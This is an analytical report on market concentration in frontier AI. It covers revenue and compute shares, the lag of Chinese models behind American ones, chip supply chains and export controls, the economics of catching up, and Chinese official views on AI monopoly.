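The HHI can be estimated without knowing whether OpenAI or Anthropic has more revenue. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore earn about 91 percent of the eight companies' total AI revenue. If they split that share evenly, the HHI is about 4,100, and if one earns twice as much as the other, it is about 4,600. Both figures are more than double the threshold for a highly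 concentrated market.

The calculation leaves out Google, Meta and others whose AI income is mixed with income from advertising and cloud services. Including them would lower the index, but probably not enough to change the conclusion. If Google earned as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do on average, the index would still be about 2,900. It would take four additional companies of that size to bring it below 1,800.

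Cloud computing, on which these developers depend, is also concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67 percent of companies' spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is therefore at least about 1,500, because it is lowest when the three shares are equal. Most of this spending goes on ordinary computing, so the figure is only a rough guide to the market for AI chips.

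### Oligopoly or contest

An oligopoly is a market in which a few sellers make most of the sales and newcomers struggle to enter. One argument for calling frontier AI an oligopoly is the cost of entry. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, and a newcomer would have to raise money on that scale before it had customers. The OECD adds that the largest companies operate at several levels of the industry at once. A company that sells cloud computing and also builds models can favour its own models, bundle them with other products, or give preferred partners earlier access.

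The OECD finds that leadership in AI models is contested and short-lived, since developers soon drop off its frontier of quality and price. Its quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. Open-weight models help competition by lowering the cost of entry and giving buyers an alternative.

The revenue figures support the OECD on one point. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to $81 billion at the end of October, which would be very unlikely if customers were locked in. However, Anthropic was already one of the five largest users of compute among frontier developers and was backed by Amazon and Google. Its rise shows that the order of the leaders can change quickly, but it is weak evidence about whether an outsider could join them.

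Falling prices are weak evidence of competition, since better chips and software also make models cheaper to run. Profit margins are a useful check because strong competition should push prices down towards costs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on running its models for customers, or about 15 cents per dollar of sales. A margin that wide could indicate little competition, but Anthropic spent most of it on computing for research into its next models. A company with secure customers would have less need to spend so heavily, so the margin fits a costly race among a few rivals at least as well as an oligopoly with little competition.

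Chinese developers offer the closest thing to a test of whether outsiders can enter the market. In September 2026, several had models within about seven months of the record, but the six leading Chinese firms earn only a tenth as much as the two American leaders. Chinese developers can still hold prices down, because a customer who finds Claude too expensive can threaten to switch to a cheap open-weight model. The revenue index therefore probably exaggerates the American leaders' power to raise prices.

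The OECD's evidence of turnover concerns models, and the ownership of compute has not turned over in the same way. The same five companies held 63 percent of compute in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. The industry is best described as an oligopoly whose members compete hard with one another but rely on a group of suppliers that changes even less. The OECD warns that preferential deals for chips and cloud services could make temporary leads permanent, as happened in search engines and social media. An early sign of this would be developers without the backing of a large cloud company falling behind the frontier while prices stop falling.

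## Comparing the United States, China and other countries

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) reports that the best Chinese models were only around 3 percent behind their American rivals in October 2026. Yet Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will probably make less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Both figures can be right because the first compares finished models and the second compares the chips developers need to train and run them.

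| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of AI compute delivered since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure since 2022 | over $865 billion | about $67 billion | 13 to 1 |
| AI revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic | six leading firms, with about a tenth as much | 10 to 1 |
| Chip output in 2026, in H100 equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 0.88 million (Huawei) | 26 to 1 |
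| Best model, September 2026 | holds the record | about six months behind | |

### Where the compute is

The shares in the first row come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and leave about 18 percent for all other countries. Epoch calculates them from customs records and adds the chips China makes itself.

China's share is uncertain because smugglers misreport their shipments. In a separate study, Epoch estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. That is a tenth of the 20 million sold worldwide by then, in line with the customs figure. If only the smuggling estimate changes, the low and high estimates put China's share at 8 and 15 percent. Some of the smuggling shows up as mismatches in trade data. China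 recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

Analysts can also list known data centres, but this undercounts China's because less information about them is public. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat such figures for China as lower bounds.

Location also doesn't show who uses the chips. If the Chinese developer Moonshot rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia to train its models, the chips appear under Malaysia in a table by location. Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its smuggling estimate.

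### Training compute

Developers in the United States and China account for almost all the compute used to train notable models. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* totals the estimated training compute of each year's models in Epoch's database by country. If a model has developers in two countries, each country is credited with half of its compute.

Poleg has to leave out every model without a numerical estimate. In Epoch AI's table of models up to December 2025, many of the best American models have none, including GPT-5.2 and most versions of Claude and Gemini, while most of the leading Chinese open-weight models have one. A single large model can also dominate the total. Epoch's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is about 120 times its estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2. The split between the United States and China therefore depends heavily on which American models have estimates.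 The finding that other countries have almost nothing is more reliable.

### How many months behind

Chinese models trailed the record score by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch measures the gap as the time since the record first passed a model's score.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, estimates the ability of AI models with a method used in school examinations. It assigns each model an ability θ and each test question a difficulty δ. The chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then checks when American models reached the same ability as a given Chinese model.

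In May 2026, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old, so CAISI put DeepSeek's lag at eight months.

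DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months, because DeepSeek chose different tests. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and some of them were not public. On one of the non-public tests, translating programs into another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. A developer could appear to have caught up by reporting only results like the mathematics scores, even if every result was accurate.

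The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap fell from 9 percent in May 2026 to 6 percent in June. Percentage gaps like these can't be converted into months, because when two models approach the maximum score on a test, the gap between their scores shrinks even if one is still much better at harder work.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused the sharpest disagreement. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that on its release in July 2026, the model beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps) in tests by the evaluator Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But *UK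 AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly worse than the latest frontier models at hacking tasks.

The measured gap also depends on the date. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind when it was released on July 16 and almost six months behind by September 1. The lag grows by a day every day until the next release, so estimates made just after a strong Chinese release will show the smallest gap.

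| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and American models, on average | 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all subjects | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.2, all subjects | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber only | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Kimi K3, all subjects | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight model, cyber only | 6–7 months |

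The lags for GLM-5.2, released in June, are measured from the release of the American models that CAISI (2026) judged most similar to it, GPT-5.2 overall and Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber. In the latest estimate, from October, Epoch AI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model in cyber, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models only four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

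About six months is the best single figure for autumn 2026, and anything from four to eight is defensible.

### Why the lag is so short

A six-month lag is surprisingly short for a country with so few chips. Training compute is growing about fivefold a year, so if compute alone determined how good a model is, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute would be more than a year behind, and one with a twenty-sixth would be two years behind.

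One explanation is that a country's total compute is a poor guide to how much goes into any one training run. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that American chips are divided among many companies and uses, and that progress depends on how much compute goes into a single project. The essay describes a scenario in which China, with a fifth of America's total compute, puts two-thirds of its own into one national effort and stays three to six months behind.

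Chinese developers may also be learning from American models. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that much of China's "apparent progress" depends on capabilities extracted from those models. The committee also recommends action against such extraction, which gives it a reason to emphasize the problem, and nobody has measured how large the effect is. If the committee is right, the six-month figure is a poor guide to what China could do alone.

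### Who makes the chips

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's AI chip output from its supply of memory. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly, and Huawei has trouble getting enough. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Half would use slower, more ordinary memory. Another 430,000 would use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, 240,000 would use Chinese HBM, and 80,000 would use HBM from further smuggling.

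Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, four times as many as Huawei, and each is rated to do roughly seven times as much arithmetic. Even using the ends of Epoch's estimates that most favor Huawei, it would produce only 6 percent as much compute as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates 4 percent for 2026, assuming that Huawei makes 2 million chips, a figure it considers very aggressive.

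Huawei sold about half of the Chinese AI cards shipped in China in 2025 (812,000 of 1.65 million), according to figures from the research firm IDC in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. If other Chinese designers' cards were as powerful as Huawei's, and Huawei's share stayed the same, all Chinese designers together would make less than 8 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

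These comparisons probably overstate Huawei's capabilities, because its software is less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia.

Nvidia and Huawei both rely on other companies to make their chips. A designer draws the circuits, and a factory that usually belongs to another company uses a lithography machine to print them with light on a silicon disc called a wafer. Memory makers supply the HBM, and a packaging plant joins the processor and memory into one device.

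| Step | Main suppliers outside China | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google and Amazon (United States) | Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon |
| Advanced lithography | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of the most advanced machines | No equivalent machine likely until after 2030 |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC, which fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
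| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT and XMC, about two generations behind |
| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Domestic plants, which still have to prove they can join larger packages reliably |

Memory limits China's AI chip production more than processors do. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Huawei processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But Chinese firms had stockpiled just over 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1 to 2 million chips, and Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output would be around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. In an optimistic case for 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

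The rest of the world had similar bottlenecks on a larger scale. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), not the processors themselves, limited AI chip production in 2025.

Chip suppliers are harder to replace than model developers. The leading developers are in two countries, but a customer who loses access to one can often switch to another within days. Chipmaking is spread over more countries, but each step has only one to three leading suppliers. If TSMC or ASML stopped work, no other company could replace it for years. The United States leads in models and chip design but depends on factories in Taiwan and South Korea and machines from the Netherlands. Epoch estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as the American one to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors.

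### Revenue, investment and talent

The six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. They make this money from consumer apps, access to their models, work for businesses and governments, and licences, and indirectly from cloud services and advertising.

Revenue is a poor guide to the quality of a country's models. Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI (2026), or about 2 percent of Anthropic's, but by mid-2026 its model was about six months behind the American frontier. Revenue matters more for future progress, because a company with few sales needs investors or the state to pay for larger training runs. Zhipu has found investors, and its market value rose from $7 billion at its stock market listing to $65 billion in July 2026.

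The spending figures in the first table come from Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?*, which warns that they may understate China's total. A few large technology companies do most of the building in the United States and report what they spend, while Chinese spending is spread over state-backed telecoms companies and many other firms. Even if China's true spending were three times the figure in the table, American companies would have spent more than four times as much.

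Talent is the one measure on which China can come first. An analysis of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, found that China produces far more top AI researchers than the United States, according to TIME. Many of them work in the United States, so it does better when researchers are counted by where they work than by where they come from. BCG Henderson Institute (2026) lists talent among the strengths behind the American lead.

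The difference may be shrinking. The share of top researchers working in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022, and more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's breakthrough had never left China to study or work. But the data on top researchers are four years old and are based on conference papers, whose authors are only a rough proxy for people who can train a frontier model.

### American export controls and their limits

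The United States restricts China's access to several parts of the AI chip supply chain. Export controls keep the Chinese chipmaker SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, and since December 2024 they have also covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Since January 2026, the US government has reviewed export licences case by case for finished chips below set limits for processing performance and memory speed. Exporters must meet six conditions, including independent laboratory reviews and caps on shipments, according to Forkast. For Nvidia's H200, they must also show that the sales won't reduce the supply for American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. Nvidia had 55 percent of card shipments in China in 2025, but its chief executive has since said that its share has fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion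 in AI chip revenue this year* (2026).

Each export control has had gaps. Smugglers move chips into China, and Chinese firms stockpiled memory chips before the rules took effect. Direct Chinese imports of American chipmaking tools fell by more than 34 percent to about $2 billion, but buyers obtained other tools through Southeast Asia. Three of the largest American toolmakers each still earned more than 30 percent of their sales from China in fiscal 2025, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*.

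The widest gap in US export controls was that, as of spring 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. It is too early to tell how well officials can enforce the rule, because they would have to find out who is behind each rental contract.

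Moonshot apparently expects losing that access to slow its releases. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the gap between the company's major releases would double to a year or more if it lost that access entirely. The sources may have an interest in making the controls look harmful or effective.

Longer gaps between releases would increase Moonshot's lag even if every new model were as close to the frontier as Kimi K3 was. If Moonshot released a model every six months, each 4.4 months behind at release, its lag would grow to 10.4 months before the next release and average 7.4 months. With yearly releases, the lag would grow to 16.4 months and average 10.4. China's overall lag would grow less, because other Chinese companies would release models in between. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions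 are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to improve Huawei's products. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* finds that the laboratories still rely on Nvidia but are exploring domestic alternatives. Each attempt to use Huawei's chips exposes faults that Huawei's engineers can fix, which could narrow the software gap within a few years. These fixes would do much less to ease the shortage of memory and advanced lithography, so for the rest of the decade the controls probably slow China more than they help it.

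### Other countries

No third country looks able to reach the frontier alone. The 18 percent of compute outside the United States and China would be about 3.6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. A country would need to give about a sixth of that to a single developer to match SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American developers that Epoch tracks. Some of the 18 percent belongs to American cloud companies, and most of it is already in use.

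France's Mistral is the best-known AI developer outside the United States and China, but its models have been well behind the leading ones. In May 2025 its Medium 3 model scored 134.9 on Epoch's index, about 12 points below OpenAI's o3, which was already on sale. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain about 8 points on the same index, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Mistral has had time to improve since Medium 3, but money remains an obstacle because American technology companies planned to spend $610 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

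A country could get closer by training a Chinese open-weight model further, but it would then depend on China continuing to publish its models. It could also pool its compute with other countries, but then it would not be acting alone.

Some of these countries have more power over frontier AI than a ranking by models or compute would show. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have no developer near the frontier, but companies there supply machines, processors and memory that American developers can't replace. Their governments could slow frontier development in the United States by restricting exports.

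## Telling whether concentration is rising or falling

The OECD's count of language-model developers rose from 9 to 47 in just over two years, but AI compute became more concentrated, with five companies raising their share of the world's total from 63 to 71 percent. Both trends can continue, because a model of any given quality gets cheaper to build each year while the best model gets more expensive. Whether the leading group shrinks depends on how well other developers keep up with that rising cost.

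### What helps the leaders pull away

Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Total budgets have grown even faster since then. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. A newcomer can avoid that cost by renting, but someone else still has to pay it.

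Revenue helps the leaders pay for this, since a better model brings in more revenue, which buys more compute to produce a better model. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, report that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. They also say this growth might not last. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold after ChatGPT came out but only threefold the next year, and the boom in coding agents could fade in the same way.

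Developers also use their own models to build the next ones. The value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use was doubling roughly every month by October 2026, according to Epoch AI. A company with a strong unreleased model could therefore improve faster than rivals limited to public ones. The size of this effect is disputed. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, attributed 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the share below half after accounting for growth in Anthropic's research compute.

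Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes the work of AI agents. If agents double the labour and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by only 46 percent, because the extra ideas must be tested on the same number of chips. If this is roughly right, automated research favours developers that already have the most compute.

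Chips are scarce as well as expensive. The largest cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still weren't buying enough compute to meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). By May, hourly chip rental prices had risen about 30 percent, which Epoch AI attributes mostly to Anthropic and OpenAI. Such increases hurt newcomers more than companies that reserved capacity years ahead. Chinese developers also face export controls.

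### What helps others catch up

Better algorithms and chips make it cheaper to match old results. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. More recently, DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that, in its own tests, its new base model performed about as well as the base version of V4 Pro, released months earlier, while using far fewer parameters for each word.

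Open-weight models give people capabilities without requiring them to train a model. In 2025 the best ones that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Publishing weights greatly increases the number of people who have a capability, but has less effect on the number who could create the next one. If the few companies that publish strong models stopped, everyone else would keep the old weights, but only the minority with the skill to improve them by further training could replace them.

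Distillation has a similar limit. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, describes how a developer can collect a large "teacher" model's step-by-step reasoning and train a smaller "student" model on it. Training the student this way is cheap, but the student gains only abilities that some teacher already has. Distillation can therefore add companies to the group just behind the leaders, but it is unlikely to put any of them in front. The leaders can also make distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning or blocking suspicious accounts.

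OpenAI published the architecture and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. As companies published less, Pilz and colleagues observe, efficiency gains came to spread mainly through employees who changed companies. But researchers don't necessarily move to small companies. When Meta tried to catch up in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg personally recruited top researchers with offers of enormous pay. This may have strengthened one more competitor, but few companies could afford to do the same.

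### Two effects of cheaper training

It is tempting to conclude that cheaper training must reduce concentration. Pilz and colleagues explain why it may not. They treat a model's performance as a function of the money spent on training compute, and suppose that each year the same money buys more performance. This has two consequences:

- The access effect: a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it.
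- The performance effect: a given budget buys a higher level, so the developers with the largest budgets reach levels that nobody had reached before.

The same algorithmic improvement that lets a start-up match last year's best model also lets the leader train a better one. Tabarrok (2026) makes a related point about customers in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. He thinks open models threaten the leaders less than they seem to, because the leaders' own models are also getting cheaper to run at every level of performance.

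An example shows how large the two effects can be. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on training this year, a mid-sized developer $100 million and a small laboratory $10 million. The cost of reaching any given capability falls 13-fold a year. The leader's budget grows fourfold a year, to $4 billion and then $16 billion, while the others' budgets stay the same. The table shows what each developer's best model would have cost to train in the first year.

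| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | $1 billion | $52 billion | $2.7 trillion |
| Mid-sized developer | $100 million | $1.3 billion | $17 billion |
| Small laboratory | $10 million | $130 million | $1.7 billion |
| Actual cost of matching the leader's first model | $1 billion | $77 million | $5.9 million |

The mid-sized developer can match the leader's first model after about 11 months, and the small laboratory after about 22. If that first model was dangerous, the world has this long before others can build one like it. Meanwhile the leader's advantage over the mid-sized developer grows from 10-fold to 160-fold, so concentration is rising by that measure even though the number of developers above the original level has gone from one to three.

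The gap can also be measured in time. The leader's level rises 52-fold a year (4 times 13). If it rose at the same pace before the example begins, the mid-sized developer starts seven months behind and ends 15 months behind. If the mid-sized developer's budget also quadrupled every year, it would stay seven months behind.

Real followers have looked more like this second case. The best Chinese models were about six months behind in autumn 2026, close to their average lag for 2023 to 2025.

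### How far to trust the example

The 13-fold figure is for the price of using a model, but the example applies it to the cost of training one. The figure comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because companies briefly charge a premium for a new capability. A developer training its own model doesn't benefit when that premium disappears.

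Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of using a model of fixed performance fell only five- to tenfold a year. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* reports that better algorithms alone halve training costs every eight months. If chip performance per dollar also doubles every two years, training costs fall about fourfold a year. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests that better algorithms could be cutting the cost of catching up by as much as 60-fold a year, though a critic there considers its estimates too high.

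At a rate of fourfold a year, the mid-sized developer would need 20 months to match the leader's first model, and the small laboratory would need 40. The leader's final advantage in effective spending would still be 160-fold, because that advantage depends only on budgets. The example is therefore a less reliable guide to how fast capabilities spread than to how budgets affect the lead.

Pilz and colleagues begin with three simplifying assumptions, which they later relax. First, they assume every budget stays constant. Letting the leaders' budgets grow widens the gap, as it does here. Second, they assume everyone shares efficiency gains equally, but leaders keep some methods secret and design their own chips. Third, they assume developers use only models they trained themselves, which leaves out open weights and paid access, the main ways for small actors to catch up.

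They also consider that performance may reach a ceiling beyond which improvement adds little practical value. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget no longer brings much advantage. If frontier models reached such a ceiling for most work, trailing developers would catch up. But in competitive fields such as financial trading, even a slightly better model can earn most of the profits.

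### What DeepSeek's R1 showed

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. According to Just Security, it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at about 4 percent of the price. Many people took the release as proof that small developers no longer needed much compute. Observers called it a "Sputnik moment", and CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* concluded that it cast doubt on the advantage American companies drew from their huge computing budgets.

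The famous $5.6 million cost figure is for V3, the earlier model from which DeepSeek made R1. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the final training run took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, and DeepSeek calculated the cost by assuming a rent of $2 an hour. The report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes staff and the purchase of the chips. The much larger sums that American executives mention probably include such costs.

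V3 was still efficient. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on better chips and performed no better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). But the comparison with Meta's model makes V3 look more exceptional than it was. Just Security estimates that improvements in algorithms and chips alone should have brought the cost of training a GPT-4-level model down to around $3 million by then. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's size and training data and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. V3 was therefore a good example of the access effect rather than a break with the trend.

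The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that DeepSeek's chief executive named access to computing power as the company's main obstacle. It adds that DeepSeek bought most of its chips while selling them to China was still legal. A developer that started later could not have done the same.

Nearly two years after DeepSeek released R1, that success looks repeatable. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company reports that its largest model beat all earlier open models at reasoning and matched the best closed ones on many reasoning tests, but trailed them in knowledge. Other Chinese developers also came close to the frontier, and by September 2026 Moonshot and Alibaba were slightly ahead of DeepSeek.

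Later evidence weighs against the stronger claim that compute no longer gave the leaders an advantage. OpenAI's compute had roughly quadrupled by the end of 2025, and DeepSeek was still about seven months behind the record in September 2026. None of the ten developers then within a year of the record was a university or a volunteer project. R1 showed that a skilled, well-funded company with a few thousand chips could follow the leaders closely, which is good for competition, but it didn't show that anyone could.

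### Could two companies use most of the world's AI compute?

OpenAI and Anthropic used slightly under a fifth of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI considered what would happen if they started with 20 percent and kept quadrupling their compute every year while the world total tripled. Their share would double in two and a half years, pass half after a little more than three, and reach about 80 percent within five.

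Epoch calls this a naive illustration, and the result is very sensitive to growth rates. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that world compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that growth continued and the two companies kept quadrupling their capacity each year, their share would double in about 19 months. If they only tripled it each year, doubling would take almost five years.

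Several things could stop them. Other companies have reserved much of the remaining compute under long contracts, although a developer can sometimes buy out those contracts. Google could keep more of its chips for its own laboratory. If Google and Meta grew as fast as the two leaders, the available compute would run out sooner, but four developers would share it instead of two.

The supply of chips and money is the firmest limit. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3 percent of US GDP, and was using up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies building them. Once the leaders used most of the compute, their own compute could grow only as fast as the total. To keep quadrupling compute, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, which Epoch thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.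 This limit is probably still some way off. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, judges from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

If the leaders' growth slows, smaller developers should find it easier to keep up. In the worked example, the gap widened only because the leader's budget grew faster than the others'.

### What to watch

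| Indicator | Recent value | What a rise would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Developers above a fixed capability level | From one to ten in the year to August 2026 (150 on Epoch's index) | Capabilities are spreading |
| Developers within six months of the record | Five in September 2026 | The leading group is growing |
| Lag of the best open-weight model | About six months in September 2026 | The leaders are pulling away, or followers have stopped publishing |
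| Share of running compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic | About 18% at the end of 2025 | Fewer developers can afford the largest training runs |
| Rental price of AI chips | Up about 30% by May 2026 | Entry is getting harder |
| Share of Anthropic's research compute used by AI-driven research | About 12% in July 2026 | The leaders' models may be speeding up their own research |

The number of developers above a fixed capability level nearly always rises because training keeps getting cheaper, so it is a poor measure of competition at the top. The number within six months of the record is a better measure. A longer lag for open-weight models is ambiguous if Chinese companies are keeping their best models closed, so the lag of those closed models should also be measured.

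Outsiders know least about automated research. The 12 percent is Anthropic's own estimate for a single week, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that developers report how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their compute, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor its own figures. One company's figures can't show whether automated research is widening its lead. If several developers published such figures, and those with the most automated research also moved further ahead of the rest, that would be strong evidence that the lead had begun to reinforce itself.

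## How Chinese officials and companies view control of AI by a few firms

Chinese officials see the concentration of AI in a few firms as a danger, alongside accidents and misuse. They worry mainly that American companies and the US government will decide who gets the best chips and models. This affects how they interpret safety warnings from abroad, because a proposal to slow frontier AI can look like a way to keep the current leaders ahead.

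### Monopoly in official speeches

Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposed technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. It also appealed to poorer countries by calling for aid "to bridge the gap in AI and its governance capacity" (quoted in Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*).

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI could become the "exclusive game" of a few countries and companies, in Reuters' translation. His exact words are hard to check because the government did not publish his full remarks, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025). The science minister, Yin Hejun, told visiting ministers that technological monopolies and AI divides were major challenges.

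A year later, Xi told the same conference that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned of "new historical injustice" (Xi, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a standard Chinese criticism of American export controls. The full text of the speech refers to countries but never to dominant companies. The clearest remark about companies came from a guest, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

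Chinese officials therefore object to AI monopoly in a narrower sense than an economist would. When Chen Yixin listed technological monopoly among AI's risks in September 2026, he too meant mainly foreign export controls.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China responded with the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li proposed in his 2025 speech. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the members.

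Cheung and Wang compare WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier to lend to developing countries. WAICO's main resource is access to models rather than finance. Xi also promised 5,000 places on training courses and seminars for people from developing countries over five years, and help for 30 countries to use a Chinese weather-warning system.

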